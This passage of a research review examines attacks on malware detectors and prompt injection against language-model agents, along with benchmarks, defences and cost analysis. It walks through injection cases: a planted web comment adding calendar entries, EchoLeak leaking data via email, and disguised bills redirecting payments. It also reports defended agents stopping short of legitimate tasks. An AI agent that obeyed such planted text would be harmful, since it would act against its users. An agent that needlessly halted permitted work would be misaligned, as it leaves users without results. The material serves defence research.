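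The researchers then attacked the detectors with altered versions of 700 malicious programs. They added material from harmless programs or extra bytes at the end of the file, neither of which changed what the programs did. The simulated attackers ranged from one who knew nothing about the detector to one who had both the signatures and the second-stage model. The standard detector was the most robust, or tied for most robust, against almost every attacker. The variant that reduced training the most was the least robust. At its best setting, its detection rate under attack was on average less than 10% below the standard detector's.

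The cut-off that saves time also lets attackers avoid the emulator. With δ at 3.7%, they only need to get the second-stage estimate below that value. Training on less data weakened the last stage too. In the detector that took the fewest resources to train, the behaviour model stopped almost none of the attacks that reached it. A developer who looked only at speed and ordinary detection would probably choose this detector, since neither measure reveals the weakness.

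In the first stage of the standard detector, signatures stopped about 75% of the attacks when the attacker did not know them and about 25% when the attacker did. Even those results may be too favourable to the detectors, because the researchers optimised the attacks against only the first two stages. Optimising against a complete detector would have meant waiting for the emulator after every attempt. Attacks that got past the first two stages also slowed the detectors down by forcing them to emulate more files.

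## Language-model agents that read untrusted text

A language-model agent is a language model connected to tools, which are functions that search the web, read email, run code or make payments. The model receives a user's request, then repeatedly calls a tool, reads the result and chooses its next step until it finishes the task. An attacker who fools an agent may be able to make it do anything its tools allow, whereas fooling a malware detector produces a wrong verdict on one file.

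### One stream of text

A language model receives its input as a single sequence of tokens, usually the developer's instructions, then the user's request, then whatever the tools return. Special markers show where each part begins, but they are also just input, and the model has to learn from training how to treat the text that follows them. Ariel Fogel, an OWASP contributor, told a security conference that no reliable mechanism enforces different levels of authority within this sequence (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). By contrast, a programmer can pass a customer's text to a database as a value, which the database will not run as a command.

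Suppose a user asks an agent to look up a museum's opening hours and add a visit to the calendar. Someone has left a comment on the museum's web page asking AI assistants to add the gift shop's sale as well.

1. The agent calls its browsing tool, which returns the text of the page, including the comment.
2. The agent's software adds this text to the model's input, after the user's request.
3. The model computes its next output from the whole sequence. If it treats the comment as part of its task, it requests two calendar entries, one for the visit and one for the sale.
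4. The software creates both entries, because the model has permission to edit the calendar.
5. The agent reports that the visit is in the calendar, and the user may not notice the other entry.

An extra calendar entry does little harm, but the same steps could send a payment or forward a private message. A spammer can affect how a filter classifies the spammer's own message, whereas the person who wrote the comment used a stranger's permissions without breaking into anything. The agent is therefore an especially open system. Its designer also can't list in advance everyone whose text it will read, so the closed-environment assumption fails along with the benign-input assumption.

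Making the agent ignore every instruction in outside text would not solve the problem. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a service that responds to a request by asking for a code it has sent to the user's inbox. The agent has to follow that instruction to finish the task.

Dhouib and colleagues also cite real attacks from 2025. In one, called EchoLeak, researchers at Aim Security showed that an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak confidential data without the recipient clicking on anything. When the recipient later asked Copilot an ordinary question, it could retrieve the email along with company documents, follow the instructions in the email and put private information into a web address. The user's software then automatically requested that address from an outside server. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers.

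EchoLeak met three conditions that the developer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": the agent had access to private data, read untrusted content and could send information out. Fogel warned that attacks can work with only two of these conditions.

### Obeying, processing and ignoring

Most tests of prompt injection count how often a model obeys the inserted text. Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*, point out that a model can avoid obeying the text either by treating it as material to work on or by leaving it out. If the task is to translate a document, leaving text out is a mistake even when an attacker wrote it. Many harmless documents, such as emails with requests and manuals with setup steps, also contain instructions.

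Their benchmark, SecFid, inserts text for which these behaviours produce different outputs. In one example, the task is to list the universities in a passage that names two, and the inserted text asks which state Stanford University is in.

- A model that obeys the inserted text answers "California".
- A model that processes it as data lists three universities, including Stanford.
- A model that ignores it lists only the original two.

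If the inserted text had only been an instruction to output a certain word, the test could not have shown whether the model processed the text or ignored it, because the list of universities would have been the same either way.

In SecFid's 1,168 examples, the model must extract names (310), count them (307), translate a text (278) or edit one (273). A question is inserted at the beginning, middle or end. Some insertions contain only the question, and others add a claim of authority or a false statement that the original task is over. An output counts as obeying if it contains the answer to the inserted question. A separate check determines whether the rest of the output processes the question as part of the task or ignores it, so an output that both translates and answers the question counts as processing and obeying. Security is the share of outputs that do not obey the question, and fidelity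 is the share that do not ignore it.

Hermon and colleagues tested 48 combinations of models, defences and reasoning settings. None scored high on both security and fidelity. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest fidelity, 96.5%, but its security was only 47.8%. The most secure combinations used SecAlign, a defence that trains a model to prefer responses that follow the user over those that follow injected instructions. Two Llama models with SecAlign reached 99.3% security, with fidelity of 71.0% for the larger and 73.9% for the smaller. Commercial models mostly fell in between. Gemini 3 Flash had 63.4% security and 90.4% fidelity, while Claude Opus 4.6 had 85.2% security and 67.7% fidelity.

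These scores make the trade-off look worse than it is, because an output can count towards fidelity without being useful. A model that obeys the inserted text, refuses the task or produces nonsense has not "ignored" the text in the benchmark's sense. The separate rates give a clearer picture:

| Model | Obeyed | Ignored | Processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52.2% | 3.5% | 57.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B with SecAlign | 0.7% | 29.0% | 70.1% |
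| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 7.7% | 50.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with SecAlign | 0.7% | 26.1% | 67.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with DefensiveTokens | 1.9% | 53.7% | 37.7% |

The undefended 70B model obeyed inserted instructions in 52.2% of cases, so it processed the text without obeying them in at most 47.8%. With SecAlign, the model processed the text without obeying them in at least 69.4% of cases. A user who wants the whole document translated and no inserted instruction obeyed should prefer the defended model, even though its fidelity score is 25.5 points lower.

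With either SecAlign or DefensiveTokens, which adds a few specially trained tokens to the model's input, models almost never obeyed injected instructions, so the two defences would score about the same on a test that measured only attack success. But in cases where the undefended 8B model had obeyed, it processed the text 54.0% of the time and ignored it 36.6% of the time with SecAlign, compared with 26.8% and 60.3% with DefensiveTokens.

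Hermon and colleagues then trained the smaller SecAlign model further, rewarding it most for processing the text and least for obeying it. They left all editing tasks out of this training and used them as a test. On these tasks, the share of cases in which the model ignored the text fell from 53.5% to 16.8%, and the share in which it obeyed fell from 1.1% to 0.7%. Most of the earlier loss of text therefore happened because SecAlign's training did not reward the model for keeping the text, and was not necessary for security.

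More reasoning also helped. At the high reasoning setting, models gained 12.6 points of security on average and lost 0.9 points of fidelity.

Hermon and colleagues extended their work to agents by inserting text into tool results in 252 scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 never called the attacker's tool, and their fidelity ranged from 53.2% to 72.6%. The researchers regard this as the same trade-off, although two undefended Llama models scored lower than all three commercial models on both security (about 73%) and fidelity (41% to 44%).

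The researchers wrote all the insertions in advance and did not adapt them to any model or defence, so the 99.3% security score does not measure security against adaptive attacks.

### The cost of a hijack and of a dropped passage

Hermon and colleagues also worked out when a system should drop a suspicious passage. Suppose the passage is unsafe with probability α. If the system keeps it, the expected cost is α × C_sec, where C_sec is the cost of a hijack. If the system drops it, the expected cost is (1 − α) × C_fid, where C_fid is the cost of losing a legitimate passage. Dropping is cheaper when

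α > C_fid / (C_fid + C_sec).

For an agent that pays bills, a hijack might cost $5,000 and the loss of a safe passage $50, so the agent should drop any passage with more than about a 1% chance of being unsafe. For a translation service with no tools, a hijack might cost $100 to correct and a missing contract clause $900, which puts the threshold at 90%. A passage with a 20% chance of being unsafe should therefore stay in the translation but not reach the payment agent. If a developer trains one threshold into a model for all customers, it will be wrong for some of them.

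The calculation assumes that the system can only keep or drop the passage, though the system might also keep it and limit what the agent can do with it. The calculation needs a good estimate of α, which is hard to get if the attacker can keep rewriting the passage until it looks safe.

### Filters that delete suspicious text

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against a simulated attacker who plants text where the agent will read it, such as in a hotel review. The attacker does not know which model or defence the agent uses, and observes only how many times the agent carries out the unwanted action. A language model then revises the text, usually over six rounds. The tests used AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in areas such as banking and travel, and AgentDyn, a more open-ended benchmark.

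One of the defences, PIGuard, scores each sentence that a tool returns and deletes those that look like injections. With DeepSeek-v4-Pro as the agent, PIGuard stopped all the fixed attacks but cut utility from 89.5% to 54.4%, or from 51 to 31 of the 57 AgentDojo tasks. The added protection was limited, because fixed attacks had succeeded less than 10% of the time on this model without any defence, and adaptive attacks still succeeded 8.2% of the time with PIGuard in place.

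The filter is weak because it relies on the wording of the text. In one test, the user asked the agent to pay a bill that an attacker had altered. The fixed attack inserted a message giving the agent orders, and PIGuard deleted most of it. The adaptive attack looked like ordinary billing information, with the attacker's account as the payee and no sentence that read like a command. PIGuard left it unchanged, and the agent paid the attacker. Legitimate documents also often contain directions, and filters of this kind delete some text that agents need.

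With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, six of the eleven setups gave these results:

| Defence | Utility | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| Reminder | 68.4% | 39.3% | 40.4% |
| PIGuard | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| ROPE | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Reminder puts a warning before each tool result, and DataFilter uses a trained language model to remove injected instructions. ROPE and CaMeL restrict what the agent can do with information from untrusted sources, rather than trying to recognise attacks. In some rows the adaptive attack did worse than the fixed one, because Ma and colleagues required it to use new text. A real attacker could use whichever attack worked better.

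More secure defences did not always reduce utility more. ROPE was much more secure than PIGuard against adaptive attacks, yet it reduced the number of completed tasks by 4, compared with 13 for PIGuard. CaMeL stopped every attack but reduced the number by 23. Several of the AutoDojo researchers also developed ROPE, so an independent test would be useful. The loss of utility can also depend on the tasks. Progent, another defence that restricts actions, reduced GPT-4o-mini's utility from 66.7% to 63.2% on AgentDojo but from 46.7% to 6.7% on AgentDyn.

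Attacks tended to succeed more often when the user left more decisions to outside text. Adaptive attacks on GPT-4o-mini with PIGuard succeeded 17.3% of the time on tasks where the user had specified everything, and 54.2% of the time on tasks where the user had let outside text determine the action itself, for example by asking the agent to do everything on an online to-do list. AgentDojo had only four tasks of the second kind, and one of the three groups of tasks in AgentDyn did not show the pattern. Still, delegating more work to an agent plausibly makes it both more useful and easier to hijack.

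### Training the model to resist injections

Developers can also train the model itself to resist attacks, as SecAlign does. *SecOPD* (Peng, Lian and colleagues, 2026) tested SecAlign on Qwen3.6-27B. SecAlign kept the model's utility and reduced the success rate of fixed attacks from 99.4% to 28.9%, but it gave little protection against PISmith, an attack that trains a separate attacking model against each defence. With ten tries at each of 1,024 text tasks, the attacking model succeeded on 97.9% of them without a defence and on 94.0% with SecAlign.

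Peng and colleagues attribute this failure to SecAlign's rating of responses as a whole. In one example, the user wanted an explanation of biodiversity, and the untrusted text included a request to add a sentence about winter. The SecAlign model explained biodiversity well but also added the sentence. A single rating for the whole response does not show which part was wrong.

Their own method, SecOPD, scores each token separately. The model in training writes a response to the text with the injection. A frozen copy of the original model receives the same task without the injection, and the software calculates how likely that copy would have been to write each token. The score is

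log(probability from the frozen copy) − log(probability from the model in training).

Suppose the model in training gives the word "winter" a probability of 0.5 and the frozen copy gives it 0.001. The score is about −6.2, so training makes the word less likely. If both give a word about ecosystems a probability of 0.3, the score is 0 and training makes that word neither more nor less likely.

The results on Qwen3.6-27B were:

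| Defence | PISmith success on text tasks | Average utility | Utility as an agent | Fixed-attack success on the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.9% | 88.1% | 92.8% | 26.7% |
| SecAlign | 94.0% | 88.5% | 92.8% | 5.5% |
| One reward per response | 61.2% | 83.1% | 82.5% | 0.7% |
| SecOPD | 9.0% | 88.1% | 90.7% | 4.7% |

SecOPD greatly improved security and left average utility unchanged across seven benchmarks, although the agent completed two fewer of 97 tasks on AgentDojo. The reduction from 94% to 9% applies only to text tasks. In Peng and colleagues' tests on agents, SecOPD was only slightly better than SecAlign. Those tests used fixed attacks, so it remains unclear how well SecOPD protects an agent from an attacker who adapts.

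*Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026) changes how the model distributes its attention. A language model contains many attention heads, and each calculates how much weight to give every earlier token. The method labels tokens as trusted or untrusted and multiplies their weights by learned factors called gates, which depend on the labels. Suppose a head gives equal weight to the user's request and an injected sentence. If the gate for untrusted text is 0.1 and the gate for trusted text is 1, the request's share of the weight rises from 50% to 91%. Each head has its own gates, so some heads can still draw content from the untrusted text while others, which help the model follow instructions, give it little weight. For Llama 3.3 70B, the method trains 46,080 parameters, compared with 349 million for SecAlign.

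Shilov and colleagues trained attacking models against several targets and tested them on agent tasks from a benchmark called InjecAgent. The most successful attacker for each combination achieved:

| Model | No defence | SecAlign | Attention gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 82% | 1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 97% | 85% | 10% |

The Llama model with SecAlign scored 99.3% for security on SecFid. The gates resisted these attacks much better, but they did not stop an attacker with full access to the model. In tests on GPT-OSS-20B, such an attacker succeeded half the time, using about three times as much computation as was needed against the undefended model.

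The gates raised Llama 3.3 70B's utility on AgentDojo from 53.7% to 58.5% but lowered it on AgentDyn from 33.7% to 18.3%. SecAlign raised utility on both, to 67.0% and 41.7%, but the model trained with it did badly on some ordinary question-answering tests. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult knowledge test, accuracy with five worked examples in the prompt fell from 56.3% to 16.1% with SecAlign and to 54.8% with the gates. The SecAlign model often answered one of the examples instead of the final question. Its accuracy did not fall without worked examples, so a developer who tested it only that way would have missed the problem.

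The gates also made GPT-OSS-20B less likely to report attacks, a drawback that utility does not measure. When asked to summarise emails and report any injected instructions, the model reported 11.0% of them without gates and 3.1% with gates. A model that disregards an attack may also fail to warn the user about it.

### Agents that stop before the task is finished

Dhouib and colleagues studied why training against injections can make agents less useful. In one example, a user asked an agent to change a password without further help. This required a verification code, which the agent could retrieve with its tools. The undefended agent retrieved the code and changed the password, but an agent trained to resist injections stopped and asked the user for the code. Its training had consistently discouraged following directions in tool results and had included few examples where it should follow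 them.

RAISED addresses this by having the model create its own practice tasks, many of which require it to follow legitimate directions from a tool. The model also writes injections for these tasks. RAISED then trains a copy of the model to produce the same outputs with an injection as the original produces without one. Unlike SecAlign, this training directly rewards the model for continuing to behave as it did before.

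With Gemma-4-12B on AgentDojo, the results were:

| Defence | Attack success | Utility without an attack | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5% | 84.5% | 64.0% |
| SecAlign | 1.1% | 77.3% | 74.8% |
| RAISED | 1.0% | 83.5% | 80.5% |

RAISED was about as secure as SecAlign but lowered utility by about one point, compared with seven for SecAlign. On AgentDyn, utility fell from 61.7% to 60.0% with RAISED and to 45.6% with SecAlign. All these tests used fixed attacks. SecAlign did poorly against adaptive attacks, so RAISED's security results may not hold against them either.

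Utility under attack rose by 16.5 points. A hijacked agent often fails to finish the user's task, so stopping the hijack lets it complete more tasks without making it more capable.

### Defences that raise utility without an attack

Some defences also improve utility when nobody is attacking. In *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) let an agent respond to injected instructions and had a stronger model explain why the correct action was better than the agent's attempts. They then trained the agent on the explanation and the correct action.

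On AgentDojo, this reduced the success of fixed attacks on Llama-3.1-8B from 7.6% to 1.3% and raised its utility from 27.8% to 37.1%. On Qwen3-8B, attack success fell from 17.0% to 1.1%, but utility also fell, from 60.8% to 51.6%. Utility may have risen for one model and fallen for the other because the training examples came from successful tool use. The Llama agent failed most ordinary tasks and had a lot to learn from these examples, while the Qwen agent was already fairly good at using tools and may have lost some of that skill. Training Llama on the same examples without injections would show how much of its improvement came from learning to use tools and how much, if any, came from the defence.

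SecAlign's effect on utility also depends on the model. Four groups of researchers tested versions of it on AgentDojo with fixed attacks:

| Model | Utility before and after | Attack success before and after | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53.7% → 67.0% | 23.1% → 2.1% | Shilov and colleagues |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 92.8% → 92.8% | 26.7% → 5.5% | Peng and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.8% → 23.7% | 7.6% → 1.0% | Wang and colleagues |
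| Gemma-4-12B | 84.5% → 77.3% | 39.5% → 1.1% | Dhouib and colleagues |

Attack success fell every time, while the change in utility ranged from a gain of 13 points to a loss of 7. How defending against these attacks affects utility therefore varies, depending on the original model, the training examples and what the training rewards. Developers can reduce any loss by improving any of these.

Some loss may still be unavoidable. Suppose a supplier really has changed banks and sends a bill with a new account number. An attacker could send exactly the same text. If the agent has no other information, it must pay both bills or neither, however good the model is. This resembles the limit that Tsipras and colleagues proved for classifiers, which also arises because attacked inputs can look the same as ordinary ones. An agent can avoid the problem by calling the supplier or asking the user for more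 information, but that takes time and makes the agent less independent. None of these experiments measures how often such cases occur in real use.

### Which results are comparable

SecOPD's 9.0% under adaptive attack and the 10% for attention gates on GPT-OSS-20B do not show that the two defences are equally good, because the tests used different models, attack methods and criteria for success. Peng and colleagues gave their attacker ten tries at making a model add something to a text answer, while Shilov and colleagues measured whether an agent called an attacker's tool.

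Two results from the same benchmark may not be comparable either. Ma and colleagues left out AgentDojo's office tasks, which make up 40 of its 97 tasks, so their utility figures differ from other groups' partly because they tested on different tasks. The choice of attack can matter even more. Fixed attacks from InjecAgent never succeeded against undefended GPT-OSS-20B, but an adaptive attacker succeeded 97% of the time.

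An agent can also have a low attack success rate because it is incapable. For example, an agent that cannot make payments cannot be tricked into paying an attacker. Shilov and colleagues tested ASIDE, a defence that changes how the model represents untrusted text, and found that GPT-OSS-20B almost completely lost its ability to use tools. Attack success is therefore informative only alongside utility, and a comparison of two defences is most reliable when both protect the same model on the same tasks, against attackers with the same number of tries.

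### Results for commercial models

AI developers publish some results in system cards, which describe a model's tests and risks. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model had the lowest attack success rate yet on a prompt-injection benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. According to Digital Applied (2026), the same card gives a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks on coding tasks, down from 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. The commentary *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* describes a further improvement in the next version's resistance to prompt injection. Anthropic also reports a clear improvement from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5.

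A success rate as low as 0.41% can still matter if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, the attacker would have a 56% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts. In practice, successes probably cluster in a few vulnerable scenarios, which would make most scenarios safer than this and a few much less safe.

Outside researchers have tested models from OpenAI and Google. Shilov and colleagues trained an attacker against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and succeeded on 36% of InjecAgent goals, although fixed attacks had never worked. Ma and colleagues found that their adaptive attacks succeeded 34.7% of the time on Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash without a defence, compared with 1.8% on Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku also had higher utility, at 70.2% compared with 63.2%. OpenAI's newer GPT-5.4-mini had 77.2% utility and 8.7% attack success, both better than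 GPT-4o-mini's 66.7% and 52.4%.

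## When security is worth its cost

Whether a more secure model is worth its cost depends on how often attackers appear and how much damage they do. In the National Academies' *Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Cybersecurity* (2019), Nicolas Papernot, then at Google Brain, applies a rule from the computer scientist Butler Lampson to machine learning. Under this rule, a defender should weigh the cost of protection against the risk of going without it, which is the cost of recovering from a loss multiplied by the probability of that loss.

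### Expected loss

Suppose a share p of all inputs are attacks. A model's expected loss per input is then

(1 − p) × e × c + p × a × k,

where e is its error rate on ordinary inputs, a is its error rate under attack, c is the cost of an ordinary error and k is the cost of an error under attack.

The best standard CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison has a clean accuracy of 99.5%. The most robust model, which comes from the RobustBench leaderboard, has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28% under AutoAttack. If the standard model gets every attacked picture wrong, a million inputs produce these numbers of errors:

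| Share of inputs that are attacks | Standard model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5,995 | 64,183 |
| 1% | 14,950 | 65,832 |
| 10% | 104,500 | 82,320 |

Switching to the robust model adds 5.9 errors per 100 ordinary pictures and prevents about 75 errors per 100 attacks. If all errors cost the same, the robust model is better only when

p / (1 − p) > 0.059 / 0.7528,

which means that more than about 7.3% of inputs must be attacks. If an error under attack costs 100 times as much as an ordinary one, the right-hand side is 100 times smaller and the threshold falls to about 0.08%, or one input in 1,300. (Hermon and colleagues' rule for dropping a suspicious passage weighs costs in the same way.)

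Raff, Benaroch and Farris published a similar calculation in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025). They assume that a robust model does as well on attacks as on ordinary inputs, which would lower the first threshold to 5.9%. They also explain why the two kinds of error can differ so much in cost. If a bank's model wrongly approves a loan to an honest customer, the customer may repay it, or a court can order repayment. A fraudster may already have moved the money to a country that won't cooperate.

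The threshold, the share of inputs that must be attacks for a robust model to be worth using, depends heavily on how much clean accuracy the model loses. The threshold falls from 7.3% to 4.8% with the newer CIFAR-10 model, which has 95.76% clean accuracy and, at 74.97%, about the same robust accuracy as the older one. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a similar comparison from 2018, in which one defence was worth using if at least 7.1% of inputs were attacks. Another defence was not the best choice at any attack rate, even though it was more robust than the undefended model and had higher clean accuracy than the first defence.

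Training a robust model also costs more, but that extra cost is spread over all the inputs the model handles. If 10% of inputs are attacks and each error costs $1, the robust model saves about $22,000 per million inputs, so it would recover an extra $100,000 in training costs after about 4.5 million inputs.

The hardest number to estimate is p, the share of inputs that are attacks. Raff and colleagues recommend that companies regularly check a random sample of inputs by hand. If a company checks 40 inputs and finds no attacks, it can be 95% confident that p is below 7.3%. To be equally confident that p is below 0.08%, it would have to check about 3,800 and find none. The more a company stands to lose from an attack, therefore, the more inputs it must check, and its checkers must be able to recognise an attack.

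### Attackers who respond to the model

So far p has been the same for both models and constant over time. Like the stationarity assumption, this is optimistic because attackers choose their targets and return to the ones where they succeed.

If 1% of inputs are attacks today, the standard model makes far fewer errors than the robust model. But if attackers learn about its weakness, the share of attacks may grow. Once attacks exceed about 6.1% of inputs, the standard model makes more errors than the robust model would at 1%. A developer should therefore compare the share of attacks each model would attract, which can't be measured from past inputs.

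A robust model can deter some attackers. If an attempt costs $2 and a success is worth $5, an attacker earns $3 per attempt against the standard model. Against the robust model, only 24.72% of attempts succeed and the attacker loses about 76 cents per attempt on average, so an attacker who wants money will stop. But if a success is worth $50, attacks remain profitable. An attacker who can keep trying different pictures will need about four attempts for each success, so the robust model makes attacks more expensive but doesn't prevent them.

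In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) borrow the term "work factor" from computer security for the effort an attack takes. They argue that a defender should look for measures that create much more work for attackers than for the defender.

By this standard, a robust model can be worse than a standard one. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary pictures until the model gets one wrong. The attack takes an average of 200 pictures against the standard model and about 16 against the robust one.

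Ian Goodfellow, one of the group, disagreed with the others about how much this matters. He argued that the number of errors usually matters less for security than whether they are easy to find and repeat and are shared between models. A gradient attack finds errors quickly and predictably, while the mistakes a model makes on ordinary pictures are scattered. Which view fits depends on the attacker. Scattered mistakes help an attacker who only needs to get any one of many offensive pictures past a filter, but not one who needs to get a particular picture through.

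### Realistic threat models

The 75.28% in the calculation applies only to attackers who start with a random picture and change each pixel value by at most 8/255. Gilmer and colleagues classify attackers by what they are free to submit, and most of their examples allow far more than this:

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with changes nobody can notice | No convincing real case found |
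| A given input with any change that keeps its content | An illegal stream of a boxing match |
| Anything that does not look suspicious | A disguise that gets a banned person past cameras and guards |
| Anything that delivers a certain content or function | Spam or malware |
| Anything at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

To see how much the limit matters, the researchers tested a model for handwritten digits that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist small changes. It was the best defence of its kind at the time, and nobody had broken it within its own rules. The researchers ignored those rules and altered only the background around each digit, which left the digit easy to read but reduced the model's accuracy to 0%. Drawing a line across the picture at a random angle also worked well, and took a median of six tries.

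If half of all attacks fool both CIFAR-10 models every time, the robust model prevents only half as many errors, and the threshold in the expected-loss calculation rises from 7.3% to 13.6%. If all attacks do, the robust model is never worth its lower accuracy on benign inputs.

Evtimov and colleagues came to a similar view after examining machine learning systems that had millions of users. They had full access to the software, and they found that unsophisticated attacks were more likely than carefully computed ones and just as hard to stop.

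### What real attackers do

An attacker may not need to fool the model. Gilmer and colleagues point out that someone who wants a driverless car to miss a stop sign could knock the sign over or put a bag on it. This takes no knowledge of machine learning, and the car has to cope with missing signs anyway. Bruce Schneier adds in *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* (Schneier on Security, first published in 2020) that a hacker who broke into the car's software could swap the labels for "stop" and "45 mi/h". He expects most attacks on machine learning systems to exploit ordinary software flaws.

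Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, studied a commercial system that detects phishing pages, fake websites that steal passwords. In July 2022 the system examined hundreds of thousands of pages and referred 9,174 to human analysts because it could not classify them with confidence. Two of the researchers reviewed about 4,600 of these to find 100 that might have been altered to evade detection. The most common tricks were changing the style of the company's name (25 pages), blurring its logo (23) and cropping (20). Some phishers left out the name or the logo.

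None of these tricks requires a gradient, and phishers have used similar ones against text-reading software for decades. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot prove how any particular page was made. The sample is also biased towards their conclusion, because it includes only pages that the system classified with low confidence. A gradient attack often causes a model to misclassify with high confidence, and the system would have let such a page through without showing it to an analyst.

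Public records contain few adversarial attacks on machine learning systems. Apruzzese and colleagues searched a database of over 1,600 reports of AI failures and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". This is weak evidence that attacks are rare, since companies may not notice or disclose them.

### Changing the system instead of the model

Raff and colleagues argue that most companies should change the system around a model before they pay for a robust one. They reviewed eight well-known cases, some of them real incidents and others demonstrations by researchers, and suggested a response to each. Five of them were:

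| Case | Suggested response |
|---|---|
| Fraudsters used stolen photos and deepfakes to pass a Chinese tax office's face recognition and obtained $77 million | Register people in person and give them a cryptographic key |
| Researchers copied a translation service for one pair of languages | None, since copying all its languages would take more work than building a rival |
| Researchers designed a sticker for a hat that stops face recognition | Crop out the sticker, which also draws attention to the wearer |
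| Researchers played a sound that made a voice-recognition system accept the wrong speaker | Accept only registered devices |
| Researchers got malware past Cylance's antivirus software by adding text from harmless programs | Use a robust model |

The Cylance attack used the same method as the good-word attack on spam filters. It was hard to prevent by other means because Cylance sold its software to home users, so anyone could take it apart and see which features the model used. Across the eight cases, Raff and colleagues found robust models most useful when users can take the model apart or when a security breach has already exposed it. They also recommend robust models for governments, for banks and other targets where a successful attack is very valuable, and for companies whose models other companies build into their own products.

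The cases show that a cheaper remedy often exists, but the researchers did not test any remedies or measure their costs. They also used their own judgement to estimate how likely each kind of attack is, and some of the estimates look too low. They put the likelihood of poisoning near zero, partly because an attacker would have to change a lot of data. Yet Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in language models with 250 documents, and an attacker could have bought control of part of two large image datasets for $60.

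Raff and colleagues also consider it impractical for an attacker to get full knowledge of a model unless there has been a breach or users have a copy of it. In Gmail's case, Google had published the file-type model, so an attacker could get this knowledge without a breach.

### Why past attacks may be a poor guide

If few attackers have targeted models so far, that may be because they had easier options. Raff and colleagues accept this, but they expect that as a company improves its ordinary security, attacking the model will eventually become the easiest way in. They advise companies to include robustness in their long-term plans.

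Security may already be worth its cost for language-model agents. An attacker can hijack an agent by leaving a comment on a web page, which is as simple as blurring a logo to fool an image classifier. Evidence that real attackers prefer simple methods is therefore a reason to protect agents, even though it is also a reason to worry less about gradient-based attacks on image classifiers.

Automation also reduces the human effort that attacks require. Apruzzese and colleagues analysed a 2021 contest in which teams altered ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors. Four teams succeeded with every page. The winners, two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, relied on their knowledge of web pages and sent only 320 queries. The fourth-placed team sent 9,982, apparently with a program that needed little human effort. The contest rewarded teams for sending few queries, but a criminal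 may care more about saving time.

Newer attacks are more automated. Ma et al. and Shilov et al. used models to attack agents, and these models succeeded in some cases where fixed attacks had never worked. The experiments show what attackers could do with little effort, but not how many are doing it.

When companies share a model, an attacker's cost per target falls further. Suppose it costs $50,000 to find a flaw and an attacker can earn $1,000 from each company that has it. If every company trains its own model and the flaws differ, no attack is worthwhile. If 1,000 companies use the same model, the attacker can spend $50,000 once and earn up to $1 million. Schneier argues that hackers have to choose their targets because they must break into computers one at a time, while attacks on models may be easier to repeat.

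Such a flaw may also remain unfixed for a long time. Evtimov and colleagues found that other software often depends on the exact pattern of a model's outputs, so engineers cannot quickly replace the model. In systems that store those outputs, the old version has to keep running until the new one has processed enough data. The researchers recommend leaving the model unchanged and putting separate defences in front of it, which engineers can update faster.

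An attack developed on one model can work on another, even if a different group trained it. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, ran nine such attacks on 181 image classifiers. Earlier tests used attacks developed on standard models, which made robust models look safer than they were. On CIFAR-10, the best attack developed on a standard model raised the robust models' average error rate by 4.6 percentage points, while the best one developed on a robust model raised it by 17.2 points, 3.73 times as much.

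Under the most effective attack on each group, average accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 94.0% to 1.6% for the standard models and from 87.7% to 70.5% for the robust ones. If an error under attack does as much harm as an ordinary one, these averages favor the robust models once attacks exceed about 8.4% of inputs, or about 10.6% for ImageNet. Both thresholds are fairly close to the 7.3% for the best individual models, so when the harms are equal, a robust classifier makes sense only under fairly heavy attack. The case for robust models is strongest where an error under attack does much more harm than an ordinary one, because then even a small rise in attacks can pass the threshold.

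### Protections outside the model

A developer can combine several layers of protection so that an attacker has to get past all of them. Apruzzese and colleagues describe how Facebook does this against spam. The first layer checks for automated activity, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for unusual behaviour, such as acting too fast. Only the fourth examines the content, using the kind of classifier that most research on attacks considers in isolation. A spammer whose post disappears usually cannot tell which layer caught it, so does not know what to change.

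Limiting an agent's permissions reduces the damage from a successful attack. An agent that can read email but not send it cannot forward a private message, even if an injection misleads it. The loss in performance depends on how much of the agent's work needs the missing permission. In the AutoDojo tests, defences of this kind prevented one agent from completing between a tenth and well over half of the tasks it could do without them.

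A company can also limit who may use a model. Raff and colleagues suggest requiring a credit card or an access key, which makes access harder or riskier for attackers. Some legitimate users will also give up at this step, and the company may not find out how many.

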